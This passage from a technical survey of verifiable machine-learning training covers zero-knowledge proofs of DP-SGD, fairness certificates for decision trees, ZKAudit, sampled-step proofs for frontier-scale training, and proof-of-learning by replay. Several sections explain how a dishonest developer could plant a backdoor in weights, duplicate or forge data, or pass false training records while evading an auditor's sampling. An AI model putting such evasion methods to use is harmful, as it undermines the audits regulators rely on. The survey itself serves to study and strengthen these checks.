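The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, the lender computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each borrower in a random batch and shrinks any gradient longer than a limit $C$. It then adds random noise to the total:

$$\hat{g}_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i \hat{g}_i + n\right)$$

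Each entry of $n$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.

Suppose a batch has two borrowers and the clipping limit is 1. The first borrower's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so clipping divides it by 5 to give (0.6, 0.8). The second borrower's gradient is (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5 and stays as it is. The sum is (0.9, 0.4). If $\sigma$ is 3, the noise might be (2.1, −3.5), which is much larger than the sum. With 1,024 borrowers like these, the sum would be about (461, 205) and the noise would still be around 3 per entry, so the model could learn. Clipping ensures that even a borrower with a gradient of (300, 400), which is very unusual, could add no more than 1 to the length of the sum.

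The lender has to prove that it chose the batches randomly, clipped every gradient, added the right noise and ran exactly the agreed number of steps, since each extra step leaks a little more about the borrowers. The noise is the hardest part, because a lender that could choose it would pick values near zero to keep the model accurate. But the regulator must not know it, or the regulator could subtract the noise and learn about the borrowers.

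### Confidential-DPproof

In the protocol of Shamsabadi and colleagues, the lender and the regulator create the seed jointly by the commit-and-reply method described earlier, so neither controls it and only the lender knows it. The seed is $s = k \oplus r$, where $k$ is the lender's random string and $r$ is the regulator's. Each bit of $s$ is 1 where $k$ and $r$ differ and 0 where they match. For example, if $k$ is 1011 and $r$ is 0110, the seed is 1101.

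The seed determines the batches and a supply of uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The proof turns these numbers into normally distributed noise with the Box–Muller transform:

$$z_1 = \sqrt{-2\ln u_1}\,\cos(2\pi u_2), \qquad z_2 = \sqrt{-2\ln u_1}\,\sin(2\pi u_2)$$

For example, $u_1 = 0.5$ and $u_2 = 0.125$ give 0.83 for both $z_1$ and $z_2$. Multiplying each by the noise multiplier of 3 and the clipping limit of 0.1 used for CIFAR-10 gives noise of 0.25.

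The lender could still give its customers a second model trained without noise, unless it also has to prove that its predictions come from the committed weights.

Shamsabadi and colleagues proved training only for logistic regression. For CIFAR-10, they used a network trained on public images to turn each image into 4,096 numbers, then trained the logistic regression on those numbers. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used a fixed mathematical transform instead.

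| Dataset | Test accuracy | Certified $\varepsilon$ | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 0.18 | 4 h |
| CIFAR-10 | 88% | 0.28 | 25 h |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 0.55 | about 100 h |
| MNIST | 98% | 0.74 | about 100 h |

Proving the individual gradients takes nearly all of this time. With 4,096 features, proving one gradient and its clipping takes 1.46 seconds, so a batch of 1,024 images takes about 25 minutes. The noise and the weight update add less than 5 seconds per batch. Over the 225 steps of the CIFAR-10 run, the total is about 94 hours, which agrees with the reported figure.

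The proof uses the same kind of tags as ZKBoost, so only the regulator who took part can rely on it. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) also notes that the two sides must exchange a large amount of data.

### What the privacy certificate leaves out

The proof shows that the lender ran DP-SGD with certain settings. A separate public calculation, called privacy accounting, converts those settings into $\varepsilon$. The proof by Shamsabadi and colleagues does not cover whether this calculation is correct.

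Their calculation does not quite fit the algorithm, because it assumes that each record enters each batch by an independent coin flip, whereas the proof shuffles the records and cuts them into batches. They say that switching to coin flips would add negligible work.

Shamsabadi and colleagues also define a change of one record differently from the accounting method they use. They define it as replacing one record with another, which can move the clipped sum by up to $2C$. The accounting method assumes that a record is added or removed, which moves the sum by at most $C$. Recalculating from their settings gives 0.55 for adding or removing a record, and the same noise would give roughly double that for replacing one.

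The accounting theory may need correcting, as *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* argues in a revised analysis. A proof of execution would still be valid after such a correction, but the $\varepsilon$ on the certificate would have to change.

The lender can also weaken the guarantee before it commits to the data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lender can do this by copying a customer's record several times. Clipping limits the influence of each record, so 20 copies have up to 20 times the influence. If the certified $\varepsilon$ is 0.55, the actual $\varepsilon$ for that customer could then be as high as 11, which allows one outcome to be about 60,000 times as likely as without the customer's data. The lender could easily evade a check for exact duplicates by changing one digit in each copy. Shamsabadi and colleagues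 suggest also proving that the lender did not spread information between records, but their system does not include such a proof.

### Private training of deep networks

VeriDP, the recursive system described earlier, extends these proofs to deep networks. Abdolmaleki and colleagues report 8.3 seconds of proving per image for ResNet18, so a single pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take almost five days. Clipping accounts for about 18% of the proving time and generating the noise for under 4%.

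VeriDP's tests measure speed, proof size and memory but not accuracy, and its published equations give reason to doubt that the networks learned anything. DP-SGD normally adds noise to the sum of the gradients and then divides by the batch size, but VeriDP's equations average the gradients first and then add noise at full strength. With a clipping limit of 10 and a noise multiplier of 1.1, each entry of the gradient receives noise of about 11, while the entire average gradient has a length of at most 10. At the learning rate of 0.01, each step would move a typical weight by about 0.1 at random. The code may divide the noise correctly, but the printed algorithm would be useless for a network with 11 million weights.

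The lender also generates VeriDP's seed without the regulator, so it can try many seeds unless the protocol adds outside randomness, which Abdolmaleki and colleagues recommend. They say in one place that the proof enforces the privacy accounting and in another that the proof doesn't certify it, so a regulator should assume it has to do the accounting itself.

*PAC to the Future* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to PAC privacy, an alternative definition of privacy, on the grounds that differential privacy makes results less useful at scale.

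### Training fair decision trees

Unlike privacy, a regulator can measure fairness on a finished model, but the result depends on which people are in the test. *Confidential-PROFITT* instead builds a fairness rule into the training of decision trees and proves that a lender followed it.

The rule limits how much each split reveals about a sensitive attribute, such as sex. Suppose eight borrowers reach a node, four women and four men. Before the split, the uncertainty about a borrower's sex is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If the split sends three women and one man to the left, and one woman and three men to the right, the uncertainty on each side falls to 0.81 bits, so the split reveals 0.19 bits about sex. A limit of 0.1 bits would rule out this split but allow one that sends two women and two men each way, which reveals nothing about sex.

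The experiments used four datasets, covering criminal reoffending, crime in local communities, credit-card defaults and income. Certification took less than two minutes and worked for two definitions of fairness, demographic parity (equal approval rates between groups) and equalized odds (equal error rates between groups).

A limit on each split does not directly limit the difference in approval rates, because the information the splits reveal can add up at each level of the tree. With a limit of 0.1 bits, a tree five levels deep could reveal up to 0.5 bits. If the two groups are equally large, that is enough to allow approval rates of 89% in one and 11% in the other. The evidence that the rule makes trees fairer comes from experiments, so a regulator would still want to measure the final gap in approval rates.

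*Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees* develops a later version that anyone can check without taking part in the proof.

### ZKAudit

A regulator may not know in advance which rules it will want to check. ZKAudit, the two-stage system mentioned in the previous section, allows for this by separating the proof of training from later audits (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024, *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*). An auditor can request any function of the committed data and weights. Because the request could in principle be for the training data itself, the developer has to be able to refuse.

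Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested a small recommender system and several versions of MobileNet v2, an image-recognition network. The 328 seconds per step that Liang and colleagues cite for ZKAudit is the time for a single image at the finest precision tested, where the smallest unit is 1/32,768. At the same speed, a batch of 32 images would take almost three hours. With a unit of 1/4,096, the time falls to 47.5 seconds per image. Each proof is about 9 kilobytes and takes 10 milliseconds to check.

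They also measured how much accuracy neural networks lose in fixed point. When they fine-tuned image models on three datasets, the fixed-point versions scored 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points below ordinary ones. In a separate test of predictions on ImageNet, a large image collection, always rounding down instead of to the nearest unit lowered accuracy by 10 to 11 points.

The cost figures are estimates, because Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran the training in full but did not produce all of the proofs.

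| Audit | Question | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Does the recommender rank a film lower than a user would expect? | $0.42 or $10.59, depending on precision |
| Counterfactual | How would recommendations change with different training inputs or settings? | $8,456 |
| Copyright | Does any of 1,020 training images resemble a rightsholder's work? | $108 |
| Demographics | How are different groups represented in the training data? | $108 |

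The counterfactual audit requires proving two training runs, so one run of the recommender costs about $4,200 to prove. The 42-cent censorship audit is meaningful only after the developer has paid for that proof.

The censorship audit estimates the film's rank from a random sample. One version samples 600 items to estimate the rank to within 5 percentage points, and the other samples 14,979 to estimate it to within 1 point. These sample sizes correspond to 90% confidence under the formula that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use. The actual errors were much smaller, at 1.1 and 0.1 points.

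The copyright audit covers only the committed images, not those used to train any public model the developer started from. Its result also depends on how the auditor measures resemblance. Like most of the systems described earlier, ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture and does not rule out manipulated data.

### Fair on the committed data, unfair to other people

A fairness certificate can hold for the committed data but fail for new applicants. Suppose a lender's decision tree approves everyone who earns more than $30,000. If 60% of women and 60% of men in the committed data earn more than that, the approval rates are equal. If the lender then opens a branch in a city where 40% of women and 70% of men do, the same tree produces a 30-percentage-point gap in approval rates there.

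A dishonest lender can create such a gap deliberately. In an attack described by Luck and colleagues, the lender sees the regulator's test records before it commits to a model. It adds those records to its training data with random labels, so that approval rates look equal across groups. It also adds nearly identical copies of each one, labelled according to the sensitive attribute. A decision tree trained honestly on this data treats the test records fairly but discriminates by that attribute on almost all other records. In a similar attack on accuracy, a model scored over 99% on the test records and below 30% on new records from the same population.

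A proof of training passes in both cases because the lender ran the algorithm correctly. Statistical tests that compare the training and test data do not reliably help, since the lender can add more copies of the test records until the two datasets look alike. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification systems and found that six, including Confidential-PROFITT and Confidential-DPproof, were at least partly vulnerable to forged data.

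For fairness and accuracy, their remedy is to test the committed model on data independent of both the model and its training data. The regulator has to keep the test records secret until the lender commits to a model, and should not reuse records the lender has seen. This adds little work for small models. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 42 seconds to prove a fairness audit of 100 boosted trees on 10,000 records.

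Even fresh test data becomes outdated if the lender's applicants change. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* addresses this with OATH, a system that checks fairness on the requests the lender receives while the model is in use.

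## Recording the whole run and proving sampled steps

The largest networks in the full-run proofs described so far have about 12 million weights, while Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued that existing systems are impractical for models that large because they translate training into finite-field arithmetic and prove every operation in each step they cover. The paper argues that neither constraint is inherent in zero-knowledge proofs. Under its proposal, the developer would commit to a record of the whole run as it happens, then prove randomly chosen parts of it. Nobody has built the complete system, so most of its figures are estimates.

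Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggested that a developer could give a verifier only hashes of its training record and open the record later, inside a computing cluster that both trust. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two earlier systems, VeriML and zkMLaaS, that prove only randomly chosen epochs and training steps.

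### What the developer records

Before training, the developer publishes

$$h = H\big(H(\text{spec}) \,\|\, R(\text{data}) \,\|\, R(w_0)\big)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $R$ is a Merkle root, $w_0$ is the list of starting weights, and $\|$ joins strings together. The specification describes one training step in machine-readable form, including the layers, the optimizer, the number formats, and the order in which the GPUs add numbers. The auditor sees only its hash, although the length of the record reveals the number of layers. As with a hidden network graph, the proof would also have to show that the secret backward pass matches the secret forward pass.

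The auditor then picks random training records, and the developer runs one step on them from the starting weights and proves that it ran the step correctly. This shows that the developer can run the training it specified.

During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six arrays per layer at every step: the layer's input and output, the output of its attention mechanism, and the three arrays that attention works from. With 126 layers, that makes 756 roots per step. The developer links the steps in a hash chain. In simplified form,

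$$a_t = H(a_{t-1} \,\|\, c_t \,\|\, n_t \,\|\, t)$$

where $c_t$ commits to the step's weights and intermediate values, and $n_t$ is a digest of the step's network traffic. Each link includes the one before it, so changing the record of step 5,000 would change every later link.

The design includes a traffic digest because all the other commitments come from the developer, which could record an invented run while its GPUs trained a different model. In the stronger version, the auditor installs a passive device that copies and hashes the traffic between servers. In the weaker version, a programmable network card does this and signs its reports. Neither can capture traffic between GPUs inside the same server.

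The device has to use SHA-256 to keep up with the network, but checking one of its Merkle paths inside a proof takes about 150,000 constraints. The GPUs therefore use Poseidon, a hash function designed for proofs, which needs about 1,500 constraints per path. The proof must show that the same number is under both Merkle roots. This requires a fixed rule for where each number appears in the network traffic, which NVIDIA's communication software does not currently provide.

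### Answering a challenge

The auditor commits to a random seed before training and reveals it only after signing the last link of the chain. The seed determines which steps, layers and array entries the developer must prove. Because the developer does not know the selection during training, it cannot confine its cheating to the unchecked parts. The commitment also prevents the auditor from changing the selection after seeing the record.

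For each chosen step, the developer loads the old weights, reruns the step on its GPUs, and passes the intermediate values to a program inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine. To check one entry of a matrix product, the program confirms that the row, column and result match the committed roots, then recomputes the entry. If the row has 16,384 numbers, this takes 16,384 multiply-adds, or about 1.5 million constraints.

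The developer can prove a sampled step only if it still has the old weights. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight takes 810 gigabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow for 100 copies, or 81 terabytes, but keeping a copy for each of 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. Checking a weight update also requires the optimizer's state. If Adam's two running averages take four bytes each per weight, every copy becomes five times as large.

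The developer could instead keep occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps between them. Alternatively, the auditor could challenge each stretch of the run before the developer deletes its records, using a separate seed for each stretch. A missing answer must then count as a failure, or the developer could deliberately delete files that would expose cheating.

### Floating-point and fixed-point proofs

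A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, which holds its significant digits. GPUs usually multiply numbers in BF16, which has 8 significant bits, and add up the products in FP32, which has 24. Each addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions can change the sum. In FP32, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice still gives 16,777,216, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218.

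Ordinary sumcheck and Freivalds' test both rely on sums that don't depend on the order, which is one reason that most systems prove a fixed-point version of training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that such a proof describes a computation that the GPUs never ran. Their design expresses the floating-point rules themselves as constraints. To multiply 1.5 by 0.75, for example, the circuit multiplies the mantissas as whole numbers and adds the exponents:

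$$(192 \times 2^{-7}) \times (192 \times 2^{-8}) = 36{,}864 \times 2^{-15} = 1.125$$

It then aligns the product with the running total, adds the two, and rounds the result to 24 bits. They estimate that each multiply-add takes about 90 constraints, within a range of 50 to 150.

A complete proof of one training step on 2,048 tokens would need roughly $2 \times 10^{17}$ constraints, which would take 1,024 GPUs about seven years at the assumed proving speed. (The reported total is $5.5 \times 10^{18}$, about 25 times what the layer sizes imply.) The design avoids a complete proof by checking only a sample of the entries in each matrix product.

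This design checks a small part of the original computation, whereas a fixed-point proof can check every operation of a modified one. If the developer trains in floating point and then proves a separate fixed-point run, the proof certifies different weights from those the developer deploys. This problem does not arise if the developer trains in fixed point and deploys the resulting model, but doing so would reduce accuracy somewhat. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured a loss of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on image models. No developer is known to have trained a frontier model in fixed point.

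The floating-point design requires the developer to be able to reproduce every bit of a step when rerunning it. GPUs normally add numbers in whatever order their parallel threads finish, so the developer must enforce a fixed order. On a 7-billion-parameter model running on eight GPUs, this slowed training by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with 8,192. These tests did not split individual matrix products across GPUs, as large runs usually do. The repeatable settings available for that case lose 64% to 89% of the communication bandwidth, and the design depends on someone writing a faster replacement. Each type of GPU also adds and rounds differently, so each needs its own circuit.

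### Sumcheck for approximate computation

Sumcheck could work directly on real numbers if the verifier accepted small discrepancies. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that proves a claimed sum is close to the true one.

A cheating prover can exploit the tolerance. Suppose its claimed total is 0.5 too high. It then has to send a polynomial $g(k)$ whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 0.5 too much, and it can choose one with an error of $0.5k^2$. In ordinary sumcheck, the verifier misses this error only if it picks $k = 0$. If the verifier picks $k$ between 0 and 1 and tolerates errors up to 0.01, the prover passes whenever $k$ is below about 0.14. Even at $k = 0.5$, the error shrinks to 0.125, and the prover can try to shrink it again in the next round.

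Bitan and colleagues show that the prover's chance of success over all rounds is at most about

$$\frac{vd}{|S|} + 2^v \left(\frac{(v+1)\,\delta}{\Delta}\right)^{1/c}$$

Here $v$ is the number of variables, $d$ is the degree in each variable, $|S|$ is the number of possible challenges, $\delta$ is the tolerance, and $\Delta$ is the error in the claim. The constant $c$ is about $2d$ when the challenges are complex numbers on the unit circle. The second term is small only if the tolerance is far smaller than the error the verifier wants to catch.

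To catch an error even half the time in the inner product of two lists of about a billion numbers, the tolerance must be $2^{111}$ times smaller than the error. Reducing the prover's chance of escaping detection below one in $2^{30}$ takes 227 bits of extra precision. FP32 has only 24 bits of precision, so the prover would have to redo the calculation at much higher precision than GPUs use in training.

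If the proof only had to show that each result is nearly right, the order of the additions would no longer matter, so the developer would not need bit-exact repeatability. However, a cheating developer could then introduce the maximum allowed error at every step, as in the earlier fine-tuning system that accepts weights within an error tolerance.

Bitan and colleagues left open how to extend their method to GKR, which proves a many-layered computation. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) provided this extension. GKR normally merges two claims about a layer into one claim at a random point on the line between their points, but that random point usually lies off the unit circle, where the error bounds no longer hold. Das and colleagues instead add the two claims using a random multiplier, which leaves both original points on the circle.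 They also set the tolerances backwards from the input layer, so that a large error in the output remains detectable at every step.

Their result is theoretical and still some way from a proof of training. The precision they need grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Their circuits contain only additions and multiplications, so functions such as ReLU would need polynomial approximations. In the zero-knowledge version, the prover sends an amount of data nearly proportional to the size of its secret input, which would be enormous for a large model. Bitan and colleagues also note that short proofs would need polynomial commitments that remain secure under approximation. If researchers solve these problems, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect an algebraic check to reduce their main proving workload by a factor of 10 to 100.

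### How much a sample catches

If a fraction $f$ of the entries are wrong and the auditor checks $k$ of them at random, the chance of missing every wrong entry is

$$(1-f)^k$$

If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random samples miss all of them is $0.99^{4605}$, or about $10^{-20}$. The same formula applies to sampled steps, but the guarantee is much weaker when only a few steps are wrong.

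| What is false | Random sample | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the entries in a matrix product | 4,605 entries | All but 1 in $10^{20}$ |
| 0.1% of the entries in a matrix product | 4,605 entries | 99% |
| 1% of the entries in an attention output | 500 entries | 99.3% |
| 10,000 of a million steps | 1,000 steps | 99.996% |
| 100 of a million steps | 1,000 steps | 10% |
| 1 of a million steps | 1,000 steps | 0.1% |

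The attention row has a smaller sample because GPUs compute attention without storing its intermediate values, so each entry takes far more work to check. The last three rows apply only if the auditor detects the fault whenever it samples a false step. The auditor may miss the fault if the developer changed only a few numbers. For instance, if the developer altered 0.01% of the entries in one weight matrix, 4,605 sampled entries would include a wrong one only 37% of the time.

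Weight updates have to be sampled too. Adam's square root and division each take about 200 constraints per weight, so checking all 405 billion weights would take about $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ constraints, six times the budget for the whole step.

### What chaining adds

In the record, each layer must start from the previous layer's committed output, and each training step from the previous step's committed weights. Suppose the developer trains honestly for 500,000 steps, edits the weights to plant a backdoor, and then trains honestly for another 500,000. At least one step in the record must then be false, because no correct training step leads from the old weights to the edited ones.

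If a developer edits the weights at one step of a million-step run, only that step is false, even though the steps are chained together. Every later step correctly updates the edited weights, so an auditor who samples 1,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of picking the false one. With a recursive proof of the full run, such as Kaizen's, the developer could not extend the proof past the false step.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare their approach to the PCP theorem, which shows that a verifier can check a long proof by reading only a few random places in it. The theorem depends on rewriting the proof in a redundant form, so that a single error spreads to a large part of it. A plain record of training lacks this redundancy, and their own security analysis gives a chance of roughly 0.1% of catching a single false step. They mention a possible upgrade that would prove every step recursively, but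 it would bring back much of the work that sampling avoids.

Whether the auditor needs to catch rare changes depends on the rule it is enforcing. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained above a threshold of about $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A developer hiding a large amount of computing has to cheat on a large scale. If it secretly trains on twice as much data as it declared, about half of the batches contain undeclared records, and seven random checks have a 99% chance of finding one. Extra steps would show up in the auditor's count of network messages. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the proofs needed to enforce such a threshold would cost only $15,000 to $25,000.

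Backdoors and forbidden data are much harder to catch, because a developer may need to falsify only a few steps. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites research showing that the number of poisoned examples needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant as models grow. A developer therefore has to falsify a smaller share of the steps in a longer run.

Hardware faults make rare changes even harder to judge. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a run of this size to have 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip produces a wrong number without reporting a problem. An honest developer could therefore fail a challenge, and a dishonest one could try to pass off its changes as faults. They list distinguishing faults from deliberate changes as an open problem.

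### Estimated costs

The estimates assume a $100 million training run of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

| Component | Share of training budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making GPU arithmetic repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Computing Merkle roots | 0.5–1.5% | Expected after optimization; a test version added 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing weights for 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Estimated |
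| Proving the answers to challenges | 0.33% | Estimated |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues round the total to between 2% and 10%. Their proving estimate covers 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 checks of one layer's forward or backward pass, 100 checks of six consecutive layers, and only 10 proofs of full steps. But they assume 1,000 sampled steps in their security calculation. Proving 1,000 full steps at their price of about $14,000 each would use 14% of the training budget.

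With only 10 full-step proofs, the auditor would have about a 10% chance of sampling a false step if 1% of steps were false. The cheaper checks would help if the developer cheated throughout those steps, but much less if each false step contained just one false matrix product out of more than 2,600. In that case, 10,000 checks of random products in a run of 100,000 steps would have about a 4% chance of hitting a false one. To have a 99% chance of catching at least one of 100 false steps in a million-step run, the auditor would need about 45,000 full-step proofs, costing around $630 million.

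The estimate per step also looks too low, because it assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens, while large training runs use batches of millions. Each entry of a weight gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch. With 4 million tokens, checking 4,605 entries of every weight gradient would increase the number of constraints almost 60-fold, to about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$. The developer could avoid this by proving only part of each sum, but that would add another level of sampling at which cheating could escape detection.

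Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for chips designed for verification. They list thirteen open problems, including several that the cost estimate assumes someone will solve. Two concern kinds of training that are already common in frontier models but that the design does not yet cover. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the model's subnetworks, so the proof would also have to show that this routing was correct. In reinforcement learning, a language model trains on text it generated, so the proof would have to cover the generation too.

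Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the proof of backpropagation their riskiest problem, and say that nobody has demonstrated one for a model with a million or more parameters. This is wrong as a general statement, since *zkDL* and Kaizen both report proofs for networks with 10 million parameters, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues themselves cite *zkDL* as handling tens of millions. Their detailed description covers a narrower problem, which is to prove gradients for a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) that match the GPU's floating-point results bit for bit. None of the fixed-point systems does that. The success of those systems still suggests that the backward pass poses no special obstacle to a proof, and that the uncertainty lies in the floating-point arithmetic and the scale.

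### Other ways to check a sample

Xia and colleagues list "commit first, prove later" as an open problem, and ask how far the overhead of constant commitment can be reduced and what the developer should store. The closest working systems they describe, and similar ones, check the sampled parts without a zero-knowledge proof. One reruns sampled blocks of a fine-tuning run in trusted hardware, adding 11% to 36% to training time. *SciCheck* (2026) has another scientist replay randomly chosen segments between committed checkpoints.

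Liu and Sharma address small edits more directly. Their system keeps a signed record of every training step, including a sketch of the weights, and replays a random 1% of the steps during training. The sketch multiplies each weight matrix by a few fixed vectors. For a row of three weights and the single vector (1, 2, 2)/3, changing any one weight changes the sketch, but raising the first weight by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves it the same. With more vectors, a developer has to change more weights in each edited row to keep the sketch the same, which makes it harder to hide an edit from a replay.

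Training a 2-billion-parameter model this way took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Replaying 1% of steps gives a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 false steps, compared with 10% for the 1,000 proofs in the million-step example. If only one step is false, replaying 1% of steps has a 1% chance of catching it. The low overheads come from a version that relies on a disguised program, which runs on the developer's machine and signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot alter this program, copy its code or imitate its output. They also describe a version that uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine instead.

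## Checking training by replaying it

A regulator that is allowed to see the lender's data and weights can check the training without a zero-knowledge proof, by rerunning parts of it and comparing the results with the lender's records. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a protocol.

Jia and colleagues wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to show that it had done the training, and a company to be able to check the work of outside computers it had hired. In both cases a cheat wants to avoid the computation that training takes, so they defined a forgery as a false record that takes less computation to make than the training itself. Their definition doesn't cover a lender that might be willing to use more computation than an honest run in order to hide a forbidden dataset.

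### The record and the tolerance

During training, the lender saves the weights every $k$ steps. It also records which examples were in each batch, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It encrypts this record for the verifier and publishes a timestamped signature of it, so that nobody else can later pass the record off as their own. The verifier then does three things:

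1. It tests whether the starting weights look like random draws from the stated distribution. In experiments on two image-recognition networks, the weights failed this test after an average of seven training steps for ResNet-20 and one for ResNet-50. If training began from an existing model, that model needs its own record.
2. It measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and picks the $Q$ largest moves in each epoch.
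3. It loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen interval, reruns the $k$ steps on the recorded batches, and compares its weights with the next checkpoint.

If $W_{t+k}$ is the recorded checkpoint and $W'_{t+k}$ is the verifier's result, the verifier accepts the interval when

$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where $d$ is a distance between lists of weights and $\delta$ is the tolerance. Suppose a model has two weights, recorded as (0.500, −0.200), and the replay gives (0.503, −0.204). The distance is 0.005, so the interval passes if $\delta$ is 0.01.

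The verifier needs a tolerance because GPUs add numbers in varying orders, which causes small differences that grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues repeated a whole ResNet-20 run with the same starting weights and batches. The two final models were 96% as far apart as two independently trained models. When they compared after every step instead, the largest difference was about 0.1% of the distance between independently trained models. The tolerance must therefore be larger than the error of an honest replay and smaller than the distance between independently trained models.

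### Storage and replay costs

For a run of $E$ epochs with $S$ steps each, the record takes up

$$\frac{E\,S}{k}\,|W|$$

where $|W|$ is the size of one checkpoint. The verifier reruns $E \cdot Q \cdot k$ steps. If the data is private, the lender also has to show the verifier the examples in those steps, which cover an expected fraction $1 - (1 - Qk/S)^E$ of the dataset.

Jia and colleagues trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps. For ResNet-50, which has about 23 million weights, these formulas give the following figures when the verifier checks one interval per epoch:

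| Steps between checkpoints | Storage | Share of the run replayed | Share of the data shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | 18 GB | 100% | 100% |
| 39 | 184 GB | 10% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 | 7.2 TB | 0.26% | 40% |

Many developers already save a checkpoint every epoch, and Jia and colleagues found that replay errors were still acceptable at that spacing. For these developers the record takes no extra storage, but each interval lasts a full epoch, so checking one in every epoch means repeating the whole run. Saving the weights at half precision would halve the storage in each row.

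### Why developers might prefer replay

Replay requires few changes to training. The lender can use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, its usual GPUs and any optimizer, including AdamW. It doesn't have to write constraints for a new type of layer, because the verifier runs the same code. Replaying a step takes about as much computation as the original, whereas proving a step of a deep network can take thousands of times as much.

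The method also sets no limit on the size of the model, as long as the verifier has hardware that can run it. That requirement is demanding for a model with hundreds of billions of weights, but it is easier to meet than proving every step.

### Why the guarantee is heuristic

The tolerance lets honest trainers pass despite hardware noise, but it can also let through records of training that never happened. Two independently trained ResNet-20 models were about 71 units apart, while replaying a single step produced an error of around 0.07. Any tolerance between those numbers satisfies Jia and colleagues' rule, but a verifier that sets it too low will reject honest trainers.

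A single distance also gives little information about which weights differ. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that several different checkpoints can fall within the same threshold. In the two-weight example, (0.509, −0.204) and (0.503, −0.195) would both pass, as would the true checkpoint. In a real network, a record can differ from the replay in millions of directions.

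To forge a zkPoT, a lender would have to break a cryptographic assumption, for example by finding two inputs with the same hash. The security of proof-of-learning doesn't rely on a hard problem of this kind. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from finished weights to a plausible starting point takes at least as much computation as training, but they could only conjecture this.

Despite the conjecture, researchers made false records that passed verification and took little computation to produce, in papers from 2022 and 2023 cited by *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). The 2023 paper first appeared as a preprint by Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, and its eight authors include all seven designers of the original scheme. Some of their false records passed even when the verifier replayed every interval,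 so checking more of the run would not have caught them.

Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently prove any version of proof-of-learning secure. A proof would require an accurate model of how hardware noise affects training. It would also have to establish whether knowing a network's final weights makes it easier to construct a valid path to them, which is an open question in learning theory. A verifier that replays only some intervals also doesn't know which ones it must check to be confident that the rest are valid.

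### Repairs to the tolerance

Fang and colleagues suggested scaling the tolerance to the size of each update. If $g$ is the recorded change in the weights over an interval and $g'$ is the replayed change, the verifier accepts when

$$\|g - g'\| < \alpha \cdot \min(\|g\|, \|g'\|)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this rule rejected all the false records known at the time. Suppose the recorded change is (3, 4), which has length 5. A replayed change of (−3, 4) differs from it by 6, so the interval fails, while (4, 3) differs by about 1.4 and passes. In general, $\alpha = 1$ ensures that the two changes point within 60 degrees of each other, which is a loose requirement.

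They also recommended that the trainer commit to all its data before verification begins, so that it can't invent suitable examples afterwards. The data can stay private until the verifier asks for it.

### Checking the training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a harder goal, which was to establish what data produced a model even if the developer would spend more than an honest run costs. The developer gives the verifier a training transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints. A seed computed from the data determines the starting weights and the order of the examples:

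$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, H(d_a) \,\|\, r\big)$$

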